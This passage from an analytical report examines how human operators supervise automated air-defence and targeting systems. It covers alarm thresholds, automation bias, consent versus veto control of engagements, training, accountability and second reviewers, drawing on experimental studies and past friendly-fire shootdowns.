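The stricter threshold removes 90% of the false alarms but misses five more errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. Ten false alarms per 1,000 tracks may be tolerable if each takes 20 seconds to check on a quiet day, but could be disastrous if each halts an engagement during a missile attack. An independent check is better on almost every measure, but a second sensor is expensive, and checks that share a data source will not achieve these figures.

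### What false alarms and misses do to the operator

An operator's response to an alarm changes with experience. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean carrying on with other work while it is silent. After many false alarms, an operator responds more slowly or not at all, so compliance falls. Misses reduce reliance, because an operator who knows the alarm may miss a problem goes back to checking the data. In experiments, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms can reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses affected only reliance.

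In Schuler's meta-analysis, people checked an aid's output against other information less often, and accepted it blindly more often, as the aid's signals became more accurate. Misses may have affected checking more than false alarms did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In one of Schuler's experiments, participants also gave up some accuracy in spotting threats to spend more time on another task. People adapted sensibly to how the aid had performed, but they have few errors to learn from when an aid seldom errs.

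In the example, the alarm stays silent on 98,902 tracks, and only one of them is wrongly identified. As with other reliable automation, an operator with other work would soon stop checking the silent tracks and would almost certainly miss that one error. Adding a good alarm therefore makes the operator's own search less useful, and anyone estimating the safety of the whole system should not assume that the operator will catch errors as well as they would without the alarm.

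Alarms that often miss events can also hurt performance, because operators have to keep watching the raw data and neglect their other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a task resembling flight control while a cockpit display warned of conflicting traffic. The pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but they did better at the flying task than with an alert that missed more conflicts. When operators can check an alarm at a glance, it may be better to accept somewhat more false alarms than more misses.

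Graded alarms are meant to avoid the dilemma by using different signals for different levels of certainty. An amber mark might mean that one source contradicts the identification, and a red mark with a sound that a second, independent source also contradicts it. In the example, the amber mark would be correct about 9 per cent of the time and the red one about 91 per cent, so they warrant different responses. However, the student pilots did no better with three levels of alert than with two. Extra levels probably help only if operators can do something different at each one, such as glance at amber and hold fire at red.

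### Do aids stop helping below 70 per cent reliability?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to improve people's performance. They combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid, and recorded whether the aid had significantly helped, hurt or made no difference in each. The line they fitted to these results crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

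Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the exercise for the FAA in *Separation Management*. They dropped studies without a proper comparison group, added newer ones and used the size of each effect. They estimated the crossover point at 65 per cent, with an interval of 39 to 72. They noted that only two of their 12 studies contained any harmful effects, and that one research group had produced both using similar tasks. Without those two studies, they would have had no crossover to estimate.

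Individual results vary widely around the line, as this selection from their data shows.

| Task | Aid's reliability | Share of alerts that were true | Effect of the aid, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search | 75% | 23% | +1.02 and +1.84 |
| Combat identification | 75% | 67% | +0.75, not significant |
| Combat identification | 88% | 80% | +1.59 |
| Simulated drone operation, with other tasks | 80% | 89% | −0.33 and −0.02, not significant |
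| Simulated flight, aid prone to false alarms | 60% | 56% | −2.37 and −2.23 |
| Simulated flight, aid prone to misses | 60% | 100% | −1.01 and +0.37, not significant |

An aid whose alerts were mostly false still helped people search a picture, presumably because it showed them where to look and checking was easy. An 80 per cent reliable aid did not help people operating a drone. At 60 per cent reliability, false alarms were far more harmful than misses in the flight task. The combat identification results are the closest to air defence, but the participants were students with no other task.

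The 70 per cent figure is also a poor guide to rare events, because reliability here means the share of all cases the aid gets right. The alarm in the example is 99 per cent reliable, although 91 per cent of its alerts are false. An alarm that never sounded would be 99.9 per cent reliable. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed an FAA program that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The program passed the test when they gave it credit for many aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, and failed when they gave it no credit for them.

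A buyer who uses 70 per cent as a pass mark could therefore accept a useless alarm or reject a useful one. For a weapon, it is better to measure the share of errors an alarm detects, the share of its alerts that are true at the base rate expected in use, and the time it takes to check an alert. An error rate of 30 per cent would be far too high for identifying aircraft, even if the aid improved students' average performance in a laboratory.

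### One redrawn engagement screen

In this example, a computer has labelled track 27 as an attacking aircraft, approaching at 250 metres per second from 40 kilometres away. An older console would show a hostile symbol, a column of figures and a button marked "Ready". The redesigned screen shows the following around the same track.

| What the operator sees | What it lets the operator catch |
|---|---|
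| A plot of altitude against distance, with the last two minutes of flight and an arrow marked "climbing" | A false report that the aircraft is diving, or a track that moves as no aircraft could |
| "For: heading towards us, no IFF reply. Against: climbing, near a civil air route. Unknown: radio contact. Assumes: armed" | An identification that depends on weak cues or an untested assumption |
| The age of each item, with old items in grey and reports from the same source grouped together | A stale IFF code, or one mistaken report that several people have repeated |
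| "IFF: 4 of 20 known friendly aircraft replying. Data link: last update 3 minutes ago" | Silence or a missing friendly symbol that is due to broken equipment |
| "80 seconds left to check", counting down | An unnecessary rush to fire |
| A button reading "Ready launcher 2: will fire at track 27 immediately" | An order to prepare that would in fact launch a missile |
| An amber mark when one source contradicts the label, and a red mark with a sound when an independent source agrees | A contradiction on a track that the operator is not looking at |

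The screen layout should reflect how much time the operator has to read it. With 20 seconds left, an operator can take in the plot, the countdown and the wording on the button, so these belong beside the track. The evidence list and the sources can sit further away, for when the operator has a minute or more. The confidence level for the computer's label could appear next to the label, but in smaller type than the evidence against the label. Designers might also hide the label at first, so that the operator judges the track before seeing it.

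No crew has tested this combination, and adding seven elements to a crowded console could slow an operator down. Researchers could test this by removing one element at a time and counting the errors that crews then miss, but the TADMUS researchers did not have the resources to do so. Even the full display would fail to reveal some errors. For example, a friendly jet with a failed radio and IFF transponder, descending straight towards the ship because its equipment is damaged, would look like an attacker on nearly every line.

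## How much should be automated, and should the operator approve or veto?

Even with a good display, designers must choose how much the computer should do before the operator has to decide anything. It could show the tracks and leave the judgement to the crew, recommend an engagement, or fire unless someone objects. Each increase in automation saves the operator work, but also takes away some of the practice and knowledge they would need if the machine were wrong.

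### What more automation gains and costs

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in terms of the "degree of automation" in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The degree rises when a machine takes on a later stage of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more of the work within a stage. As it rises, routine performance is expected to improve and workload to fall, but people are expected to cope worse if the automation fails.

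Onnasch led the main test, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by score, then used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently the two rankings agreed. A tau of +1 means that every step up in automation came with a higher score, −1 means that every step up came with a lower one, and 0 means no consistent pattern.

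| Measure | Studies | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern was sharper in six experiments that compared help with analysing information to help with choosing an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people who still choose the action themselves are better prepared to take over. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by the same Berlin team, including the life-support study by Manzey and colleagues.

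Tau also measures how consistent a decline is, not its size, so a small decline in every experiment would give −1. A "breakdown" in the meta-analysis meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. A crew with a misidentified track has a different problem, because the system keeps running and looks normal. The meta-analysis counted missed automation errors of that kind under situation awareness, where five studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

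### Information or a recommendation

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes two experiments that come closer to a weapons operator's task. In one, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify and engage targets in a simulated air defence task. Some received information about a target's status, and others received a recommended identification. Imperfect recommendations did more harm than imperfect status information.

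Rovira and colleagues (2007) asked participants to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and a friendly unit to engage it. One aid only listed possible pairings, with facts such as the distance between the units. The other three recommended pairings. One ranked every pairing, one showed the top three, and one showed only the best. When the aids were right, accuracy improved, and it improved most with the aid that showed only the best pairing. The recommendations also made decisions faster.

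When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain list. Ranking every option did not prevent this, even though the better choice was still on the screen. The drop was also larger when the aids were right 80 per cent of the time than when they were right 60 per cent.

These results support automating information heavily and decisions less, but automated information can also mislead operators. In a more recent simulation of air traffic control, 192 participants used automation that highlighted conflicts between aircraft, automation that resolved them, or both. The automation failed once. When only the resolving function failed, people who also had highlighting noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people without it, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But when the highlighting failed for people who had only that function,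 their miss rate was 42 points higher than that of people whose resolving function had failed. They had apparently relied on the highlighting to direct their attention.

An air defence system's "hostile" label is similar information, because it directs the operator's attention and everything that follows depends on it.

Generative AI makes it harder to separate information from decisions. catlab (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that generative AI automates all the stages at once, and asks whether the lumberjack effect will persist, grow or change form. If a model reads intelligence reports, summarises them and proposes a target, the operator does not have to work with the evidence at any stage.

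### Retargeting a Tomahawk

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain examined this choice for the Tomahawk cruise missile. The US Navy was designing a version that operators could redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 in a single strike. Cummings and Guerlain mapped the steps between an order to retarget and a new missile assignment. At each step, they asked what the operator would no longer know if a computer did the work.

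Some steps follow fixed rules, such as searching 128 missiles for those with enough fuel and the right warhead. A computer can do this, and the operator loses nothing by seeing only the result. Choosing the best of the remaining missiles is harder to automate because the operator may know something the computer does not. For example, an intelligence agency may have warned that another target is about to appear, or one missile's communications may be failing.

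The researchers then tested how much help to give operators with the retargeting decision. Sixty-four engineering students had about 90 minutes of training and completed two trials with a paper prototype, a table of missile data shown either alone or with icons marking suggested solutions. The suggestions did not reliably improve performance, and the results showed a potential for automation bias, so the researchers kept automation of the decision to a minimum.

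A study of students working on paper can't show how often a naval crew would accept a wrong missile recommendation. The experiment by Rovira and colleagues is better evidence of how much it matters whether the advice is right. The mapping method is more useful for other weapons because it separates filtering by fixed rules from choices that depend on outside knowledge.

### Do experienced crews escape the trade-off?

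Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students as participants. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) doubted that the results applied to professionals doing realistic work. They compared six studies with realistic tasks, including two of their own from nuclear control-room simulators. None of the six showed that more automation made people worse at handling a failure, although some did not measure this.

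*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports one of these experiments in full. Eight licensed crews ran a simulated plant with four degrees of automation in their operating procedures. During each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to compensate. With more automation, situation awareness rose, and there was no measurable effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the stuck valve.

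Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The valve had failed, but the automated procedures had kept working, and an aid that helps people manage faults should help when a fault occurs. They also objected to measuring situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, since an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. Operators did report more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, which supports the lumberjack effect.

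Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The extra data weaken the objection about numbers but don't address the one about the valve. The false track before the second Patriot shootdown in 2003 was an error by the automation itself, whereas the power-plant experiment is closer to a launcher jamming while the combat system works correctly. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that experienced crews will catch a wrong identification.

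### What happens when nobody answers

Consent control and veto control produce the same result if the operator answers in time and judges a track the same way in either mode. The choice between them matters when the operator answers late or not at all.

| Operator's situation | Consent control | Veto control |
|---|---|---|
| Absent or distracted | Nothing launches, so a real attacker may get through | The missile launches, even at a misidentified aircraft |
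| Overloaded | Requests queue, and some threats arrive before an answer | Engagements go ahead, along with any unchecked errors |
| Late | The interceptor may launch too late to hit | The missile is already flying, and the operator can only try to abort it |

Let N be the number of proposed engagements, r the share that are right and m the share that get no answer in time. Compared with consent control, veto control adds

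right engagements = N × r × m,

wrong engagements = N × (1 − r) × m.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 engagements, 98 per cent of them right, and the operator fails to answer 10 per cent. Under veto control the system carries out the 100 unanswered engagements, 98 right and two wrong, whereas under consent control it carries out none of them. Veto control is therefore better if a wrong engagement is less than 49 times as bad as a missed threat. This threshold does not depend on the share of requests left unanswered, so a busier crew makes the choice of mode more important but does not change which mode is better.

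The ratio of correct to mistaken engagements depends heavily on what is in the sky. During a mass missile attack, nearly every proposed engagement may be correct, which favours veto control. Near a civil air route, or when friendly aircraft are returning to base, far fewer may be correct. Hawley's count of two friendly aircraft in 11 Patriot engagements gives a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If that small sample is representative, automatic mode was the better choice in 2003 only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as missing a missile.

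Experiments tend to favour consent control, in which the system acts only if the operator approves, though none reproduces an air defence crew. When Ruff and colleagues compared levels of automation for people controlling simulated remotely operated vehicles, consent control had clear advantages over both veto and manual control. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots doing a flight task responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but left weapon release to them than when it did everything.

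The four-drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues also compared levels of automation. Veto control gave the best results on several measures, but operators who used it showed signs of automation bias. The experiment had only three people at each level, which is too few to determine which mode is better.

### How approval becomes a reflex

Consent control prevents errors only if the operator judges each request before approving it. When nearly every request is right, checking rarely catches an error, and approving soon becomes as automatic as dismissing a familiar computer warning.

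Another cause, according to Cummings and Guerlain, is that operators who receive a finished proposal have not learned about the alternatives and their drawbacks by working through the decision, so they may not know enough to refuse it. This danger exists under both consent and veto control, because the operator enters at the end in either mode.

Suppose an operator approves a share g of requests without looking, and catches a share c of the errors in the rest. The catch rate is then

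catch rate = (1 − g) × c.

If an operator under consent control approves 80 per cent of requests by reflex and catches 70 per cent of the errors in the requests they examine, they catch 14 per cent of all errors. An equally skilled operator under veto control who examines 30 per cent of engagements would catch 21 per cent. Consent control would still be safer when nobody is at the console. But it also records a person's approval of every shot, so commanders can come to believe that someone checked them all.

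### When approval takes too long

Ballistic missiles leave little time for individual approvals. Suppose a radar confirms a missile's track at 200 kilometres, the missile is travelling at two kilometres per second, and an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach it. The missile will arrive in 100 seconds, so the crew has 60 seconds to decide. That may be enough for one missile. If 12 arrive together, the crew has five seconds for each. If each approval takes ten seconds, the crew can launch at only six of them, even if every decision is right.

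Commanders can instead have the crew approve the conditions for firing before the attack, while there is still time to exercise judgement. A crew might allow automatic fire for the next ten minutes at any track that follows a ballistic path, is heading for the defended area and appears on two independent radars. Anything that flies like an aircraft would still need individual approval. The crew could tighten these conditions when friendly jets are due back, or loosen them if a mass attack begins.

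*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* recommends software of this kind, which lets operators decide before a mission when automation should take over. It cites the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter pilots that passed simulator and flight tests. However, such rules cover only events that someone has foreseen. A rule allowing fire at ballistic tracks would not by itself have stopped the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, because the system reported the false track as a ballistic missile. Requiring a second radar to confirm the track might have stopped it, unless the same interference affected both radars.

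In a simulation with several unmanned vehicles, operators could change the system's logic by setting the goals that an automated planner used to evaluate plans. Those who could combine several goals had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity than those limited to one goal at a time, and they adjusted the settings less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly.

### Keeping the operator's judgement active

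One way to prevent reflexive approval is to have operators record their own identification before they see the machine's. The crew can then take a closer look at the cases where the two differ. Suppose a system misidentifies 20 of 1,000 tracks, and an operator working independently is right 85 per cent of the time. The operator will disagree with 17 of the 20 errors and with 147 of the 980 correct identifications. Reviewing those 164 cases gives the crew a chance to catch 85 per cent of the errors, although the machine will be wrong in only about one case in ten.

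Recording operators' views before they see the system's advice preserves independent evidence, but the benefit disappears if they resolve disagreements badly. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants answered before they saw the system's advice, yet their final answers were still less accurate than the system's own. Because a disagreement doesn't show which view is right, it needs to lead to a new check, such as a radio call or another sensor, and not just to a choice between the two.

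Withholding the computer's label also takes time. In the earlier example of 1,000 target recommendations a day with two reviews each, an extra 30 seconds per review adds almost 17 hours of work a day. That would require about one more reviewer on duty around the clock. In air defence, the computer could withhold its label only when there is enough time, and show it immediately for fast threats.

Required checks take less time if they cover only selected cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and 200 have warning signs such as old data or conflicting reports. If those 200 include 35 of the errors, and a thorough check catches 80 per cent of the errors it covers, checking them will catch 28. Checking 200 at random would catch only about eight. A small random sample of the remaining cases is still worth checking, because it can reveal errors without warning signs.

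The check must also require the operator to take in the evidence. In the first life-support experiment, most of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, so requiring them to open a panel or tick a box would not have helped. Before unlocking the approval button, the system could instead ask the operator to enter whether the aircraft is climbing. That is harder to do without looking, but even that can become routine if the answer is nearly always the same.

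Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change. Hilburn and colleagues (1997) gave military air traffic controllers an aid for planning descents. Physiological measures showed a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. Parasuraman and colleagues (2007) had people supervise an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle while watching a map for changes. The computer took over target identification only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes. People with this adaptive aid later noticed more changes than those whose aid came on regardless of their performance. Both groups reported less workload than people with no aid.

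Adaptive automation has drawbacks for weapons. A computer needs tens of seconds to several minutes to judge that an operator's performance is slipping, which may be longer than the engagement. A system that changes its own behaviour can also be hard to predict. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* suggests that the computer should either ask permission before taking over a task or announce that it will take over unless the operator overrides it, which is again a choice between consent and veto. In 2003, a Patriot commander misjudged what an order would do while batteries were in automatic mode. Letting the computer change the firing mode would make that mistake easier to make, so adaptive automation is safer for sorting tracks than for controlling launches.

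### Would the machine do better alone?

An operator can also make a good system worse by stopping engagements that should have gone ahead. If a machine is wrong in a share e of cases, the operator catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overrules a share k of its right outputs, then over N cases

errors removed = N × e × c,

errors added = N × (1 − e) × k.

If an automated system proposes 1,000 engagements and ten are wrong, an operator who catches a third of the errors and stops 1 per cent of the right engagements removes about three errors and adds about ten. The system would be more accurate without the operator. But the operator is still worth having if a wrong engagement is more than about three times as bad as stopping a right one, which may well be true when the target could be an airliner.

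Experiments suggest that people often reduce accuracy in this way. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Together they tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

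Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since. If the pattern still holds, adding a person now lowers accuracy in more tasks. The face-matching experiment, published in 2025, fits the pattern, since participants scored at least 12 percentage points below the system they were using.

Such experiments may understate what a person can add to a weapon system, because the person usually judges the same picture or data as the machine. People add more when they have evidence the machine lacks than when they recheck its output. In the accidents described earlier, some of the most useful information came from other sources. The crew of the USS *Gettysburg* could have learned from a flight plan that friendly jets were still in the air, and an analyst had noted that the site in Minab had changed.

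Averages over separate cases also don't capture the value of stopping a repeated error. If interference would cause ten wrong engagements in a row, an operator who halts the system after the first prevents the other nine. An operator who is poor at judging single tracks may therefore still be worth having, as long as someone notices the first error quickly.

The case for removing the operator is strongest in ballistic missile defence, where there is little time and a missile's path is hard to mistake for an airliner's. People must still decide when the system may fire by itself, and must stop it if it malfunctions. The case is much weaker for identifying aircraft or choosing ground targets, which depend more on context and often allow time for an independent check.

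### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Many arguments for human control are about performance. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* says that people must always be able to override lethal systems, both for safety and to avoid friendly fire, handle unexpected events and respond to changes in a commander's goals. A more capable machine could weaken the first three reasons, and experiments could test by how much.

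Legal and moral arguments for human control can hold however accurate the machine is. For example, someone may believe that a person should answer for each decision to kill, or that it is wrong to leave such a decision to a machine. But neither belief is evidence that the person will catch mistakes.

Armed forces that keep a person involved for legal or moral reasons still have to decide what that person does. An operator who approves requests by reflex satisfies a rule that a human must press the button, but hardly makes the decision that the moral argument calls for. A commander who sets the conditions for automatic fire, knows which aircraft are in the area and can halt the system may exercise more judgement without approving individual shots. That is enough only if the law or the moral principle requires a human decision about the conditions for attack and not about each target, which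 cannot be determined from accuracy figures.

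## Do training, accountability and a second person help?

Once a weapon is in service, commanders can seldom change its displays or how it divides work with its operator. They can train the operator, hold the operator to account, or put a second person at the console. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects both experts and novices, working alone or in teams. Researchers have reported that training helped in other experiments, in one case cutting omission errors from 80 per cent to 18. These findings are compatible because training can reduce errors without preventing them entirely, and because "training" covers several quite different things.

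### Warnings, practice and experience of failure

The simplest training is a warning that the machine can make mistakes. Participants in the original flight simulator experiment were warned of this and still followed 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions.

Skitka's NASA report describes a second experiment on the same simulator, which tested stronger instructions on 144 students working alone or in pairs. The experimenters told some crews that they could check the aid's directives, and others that they had to. A third group also had to check every directive, but the experimenters first explained that people rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and told them how to avoid both.

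Crews told they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, crews told they must check followed 3.31, and crews taught about the errors followed 2.59. Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because crews have no instruction on the screen to remind them of the warning when the aid misses an event.

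Explaining the errors prevented about a third of the commission errors, but crews still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. The reported results do not cover how crews treated correct instructions, so some of the gain may have come from crews becoming more suspicious of all instructions.

Practice at checking teaches a skill that an order to check does not. A 45-minute session of such practice halved wrong decisions among aircrew judging drones' target proposals. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that simply spending more time with a reliable machine does not cure complacency.

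Trainers can also let people experience the machine's failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this in 2008 with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a life-support simulation like the one in Manzey's later experiments, with an aid that reported and diagnosed faults. All the students heard that the aid could fail. Half also experienced it failing to report two of the ten faults during training. In the test, the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

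| | Only warned about failures | Also experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no fault was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

The group that had only heard a warning caught up after one real failure. For a weapons crew, the first real failure could be a shootdown, which is a good reason to have crews experience a failure in a simulator first.

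Experience of missed faults did not reduce commission errors. Both groups checked about 60 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74 per cent of all participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues also describe, found the reverse effect, in that wrong diagnoses during training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly but not to watch more closely when the aid reported nothing. Participants learned to distrust only the function that had failed during training. A crew that has practised only with false tracks may therefore be no better prepared for a missed missile or a wrong identification.

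These experiments were small and tested people on the same day they were trained. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affect users more strongly than its successes. But a crew may then work for months without seeing another failure, and we cannot assume the lesson lasts that long.

Training in AI has not made professionals immune to automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, compared doctors who received some wrong advice from a language model with doctors who received only correct advice. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that doctors given only correct advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnosis, and those given some wrong advice scored about 14 points lower. Patel concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem".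 The trial cannot support this because it included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. In the West Point comparison, Kahn and colleagues found less automation bias in cadets than in civilians but could not show that education was the reason.

### Planting test cases

Airport software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag so that screeners see threats more often. This method is called threat image projection. When the screener presses a button to report the item, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. Airports typically do this with 1 to 4 per cent of bags. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the base rate of real threats well below 1 per cent.

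Signal detection theory predicts that planted cases will make a watcher more willing to report, but no better at telling signals from harmless events. In the earlier base-rate example, a watcher following the best policy catches fewer than 1 per cent of signals if one event in 1,000 is a signal. If planted cases raise the apparent rate to three in 100, the watcher should catch about 23 per cent and raise false alarms on about three harmless events in 1,000.

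Planted images also measure how well people are watching. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 per cent better odds of catching the real item.

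The scores still overstated the screeners' performance, since screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items. An earlier study found that about a third of planted images looked unrealistic, and screeners may learn to recognise images they see repeatedly. They may also assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. For these reasons, Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep their covert tests.

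The study showed that planted images measure skill, but it did not test whether they help people catch more real threats. In medical imaging, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Copying the airport method directly into air defence could make a crew more dangerous, because planted attackers would make it readier to fire. Planted bombs make airport screeners readier to stop a bag, but that only delays a passenger by a few minutes. To help crews catch more automation errors, trainers would have to plant those errors, such as an airliner that the system has labelled hostile.

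Even this is hazardous on a live weapon. The false track in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 led to a launch, and a planted track could do the same if the battery were in automatic mode or someone forgot which tracks were tests. It could also spread over a data link to units that know nothing about the test, or occupy the operator when a real missile appears. Crews who expect tests may dismiss a real attack as another one. A crew cannot reverse a launch, whereas airport screeners can remove the planted image and screen the bag again.

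Simulators avoid these dangers, and so do consoles whose launchers are physically disconnected while another battery covers the area. But the crew then knows that it is in an exercise, which probably makes it more alert than on an ordinary watch. Measuring one person's performance also takes many cases. Screeners needed roughly 100 planted images each before their scores were reliable enough for a rough comparison, so an operator who saw one planted case per watch would need about 100 watches.

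### What the operator has to answer for

*International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students justify their strategies and results in the flight simulator. Cummings reports that this reduced omission and commission errors and improved overall performance. Students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for response speed or the tracking task.

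Accountability also helped in a task closer to air defence. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students made more identification errors with the less reliable aid, unless they knew they would be held accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found no significant effect on performance when they made some professional pilots accountable in a simulated cockpit. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Pilots may also take accountability for granted in a way that students do not, in which case the experiment would have added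 little to what they already felt.

For a weapons crew, these results favour asking operators to explain how they reached their decisions, including those that turned out well. By contrast, punishing operators only for hitting friendly aircraft gives them a reason to hold fire too often, and punishing them only for failing to stop missiles gives them a reason to fire too readily. Rewarding speed leaves less time for checking, even if the written rules require it.

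### The moral buffer

An operator can be formally accountable and still not feel responsible. The ICRC warned of a "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility onto the machine. Cummings argues that the interface also distances them from the harm they do, because the screen hides the victims. When several people share the system, each can pass responsibility to the computer as well as to the others.

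Cummings's evidence comes from other settings. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's figures, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim and 35 per cent when the victim was out of sight. The military historian Dave Grossman reported that soldiers sometimes refuse to kill at close quarters but almost never refuse to fire from a distance.

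These findings support an effect of distance, but neither study compared interfaces. An air defence crew is far from its target whatever the screen shows, so a test of the moral buffer would have to keep the distance constant and change only the interface. For example, the interface could state or omit how many people may be aboard an aircraft, or present the same engagement as the machine's recommendation or as the operator's own choice. The test would need to measure whether operators checked more and caught more errors. Greater reluctance to fire would not be enough, because it could also lead them to reject correct engagements.

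The closest evidence on checking comes from the original flight simulator experiment, where participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors. This was a correlation, and the participants were students monitoring gauges with nobody at risk. The moral buffer is therefore plausible, but experiments on weapon interfaces have not yet established it.

### Two people at the same screen

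Adding a second person may not raise the catch rate, because people often make less effort when they share a task, which social psychologists call social loafing. Skitka's NASA report cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone.

The report's own experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, a pilot operated the controls and a co-pilot shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, crews missed 31 per cent of the events the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss only about 10 per cent of the same events. An experiment of this size should have revealed a difference that large.

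The co-pilots were busy and could not press the buttons themselves, so a reviewer with no other task might still help. Two-person crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias in a parallel simulation, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

Even an attentive second reviewer cannot see what the shared screen leaves out. Suppose a system makes 100 errors. The screen gives no sign of H of them, and each reviewer independently misses a share q of the other V. With n reviewers,

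errors missed = H + V × qⁿ.

If H is 20, V is 80 and q is 12.5 per cent, one reviewer misses 30 errors. The table compares this case with one where each reviewer also misses 30 errors, but all the misses are independent.

| Reviewers | Errors missed, all misses independent | Errors missed, same screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 |

A third reviewer looking at the same screen adds almost nothing. A second reviewer with another radar's picture or the day's flight plan could catch some of the 20 errors that can't be seen on the shared screen. Reviewers can also influence each other by talking, as when one calls out "hostile" before the other has looked, so the second person should record a judgement before hearing the first person's.

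The crew also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose two independent reviewers each catch 70 per cent of errors and wrongly stop 5 per cent of correct engagements. If either can stop an engagement, together they catch 91 per cent of errors and wrongly stop almost 10 per cent of correct engagements. If both must agree to stop it, those figures fall to 49 per cent and 0.25 per cent. A second person who may only advise adds less protection than one who can stop an engagement, particularly on a watch like that of the USS *Gettysburg*, where investigators found too little forceful backup.

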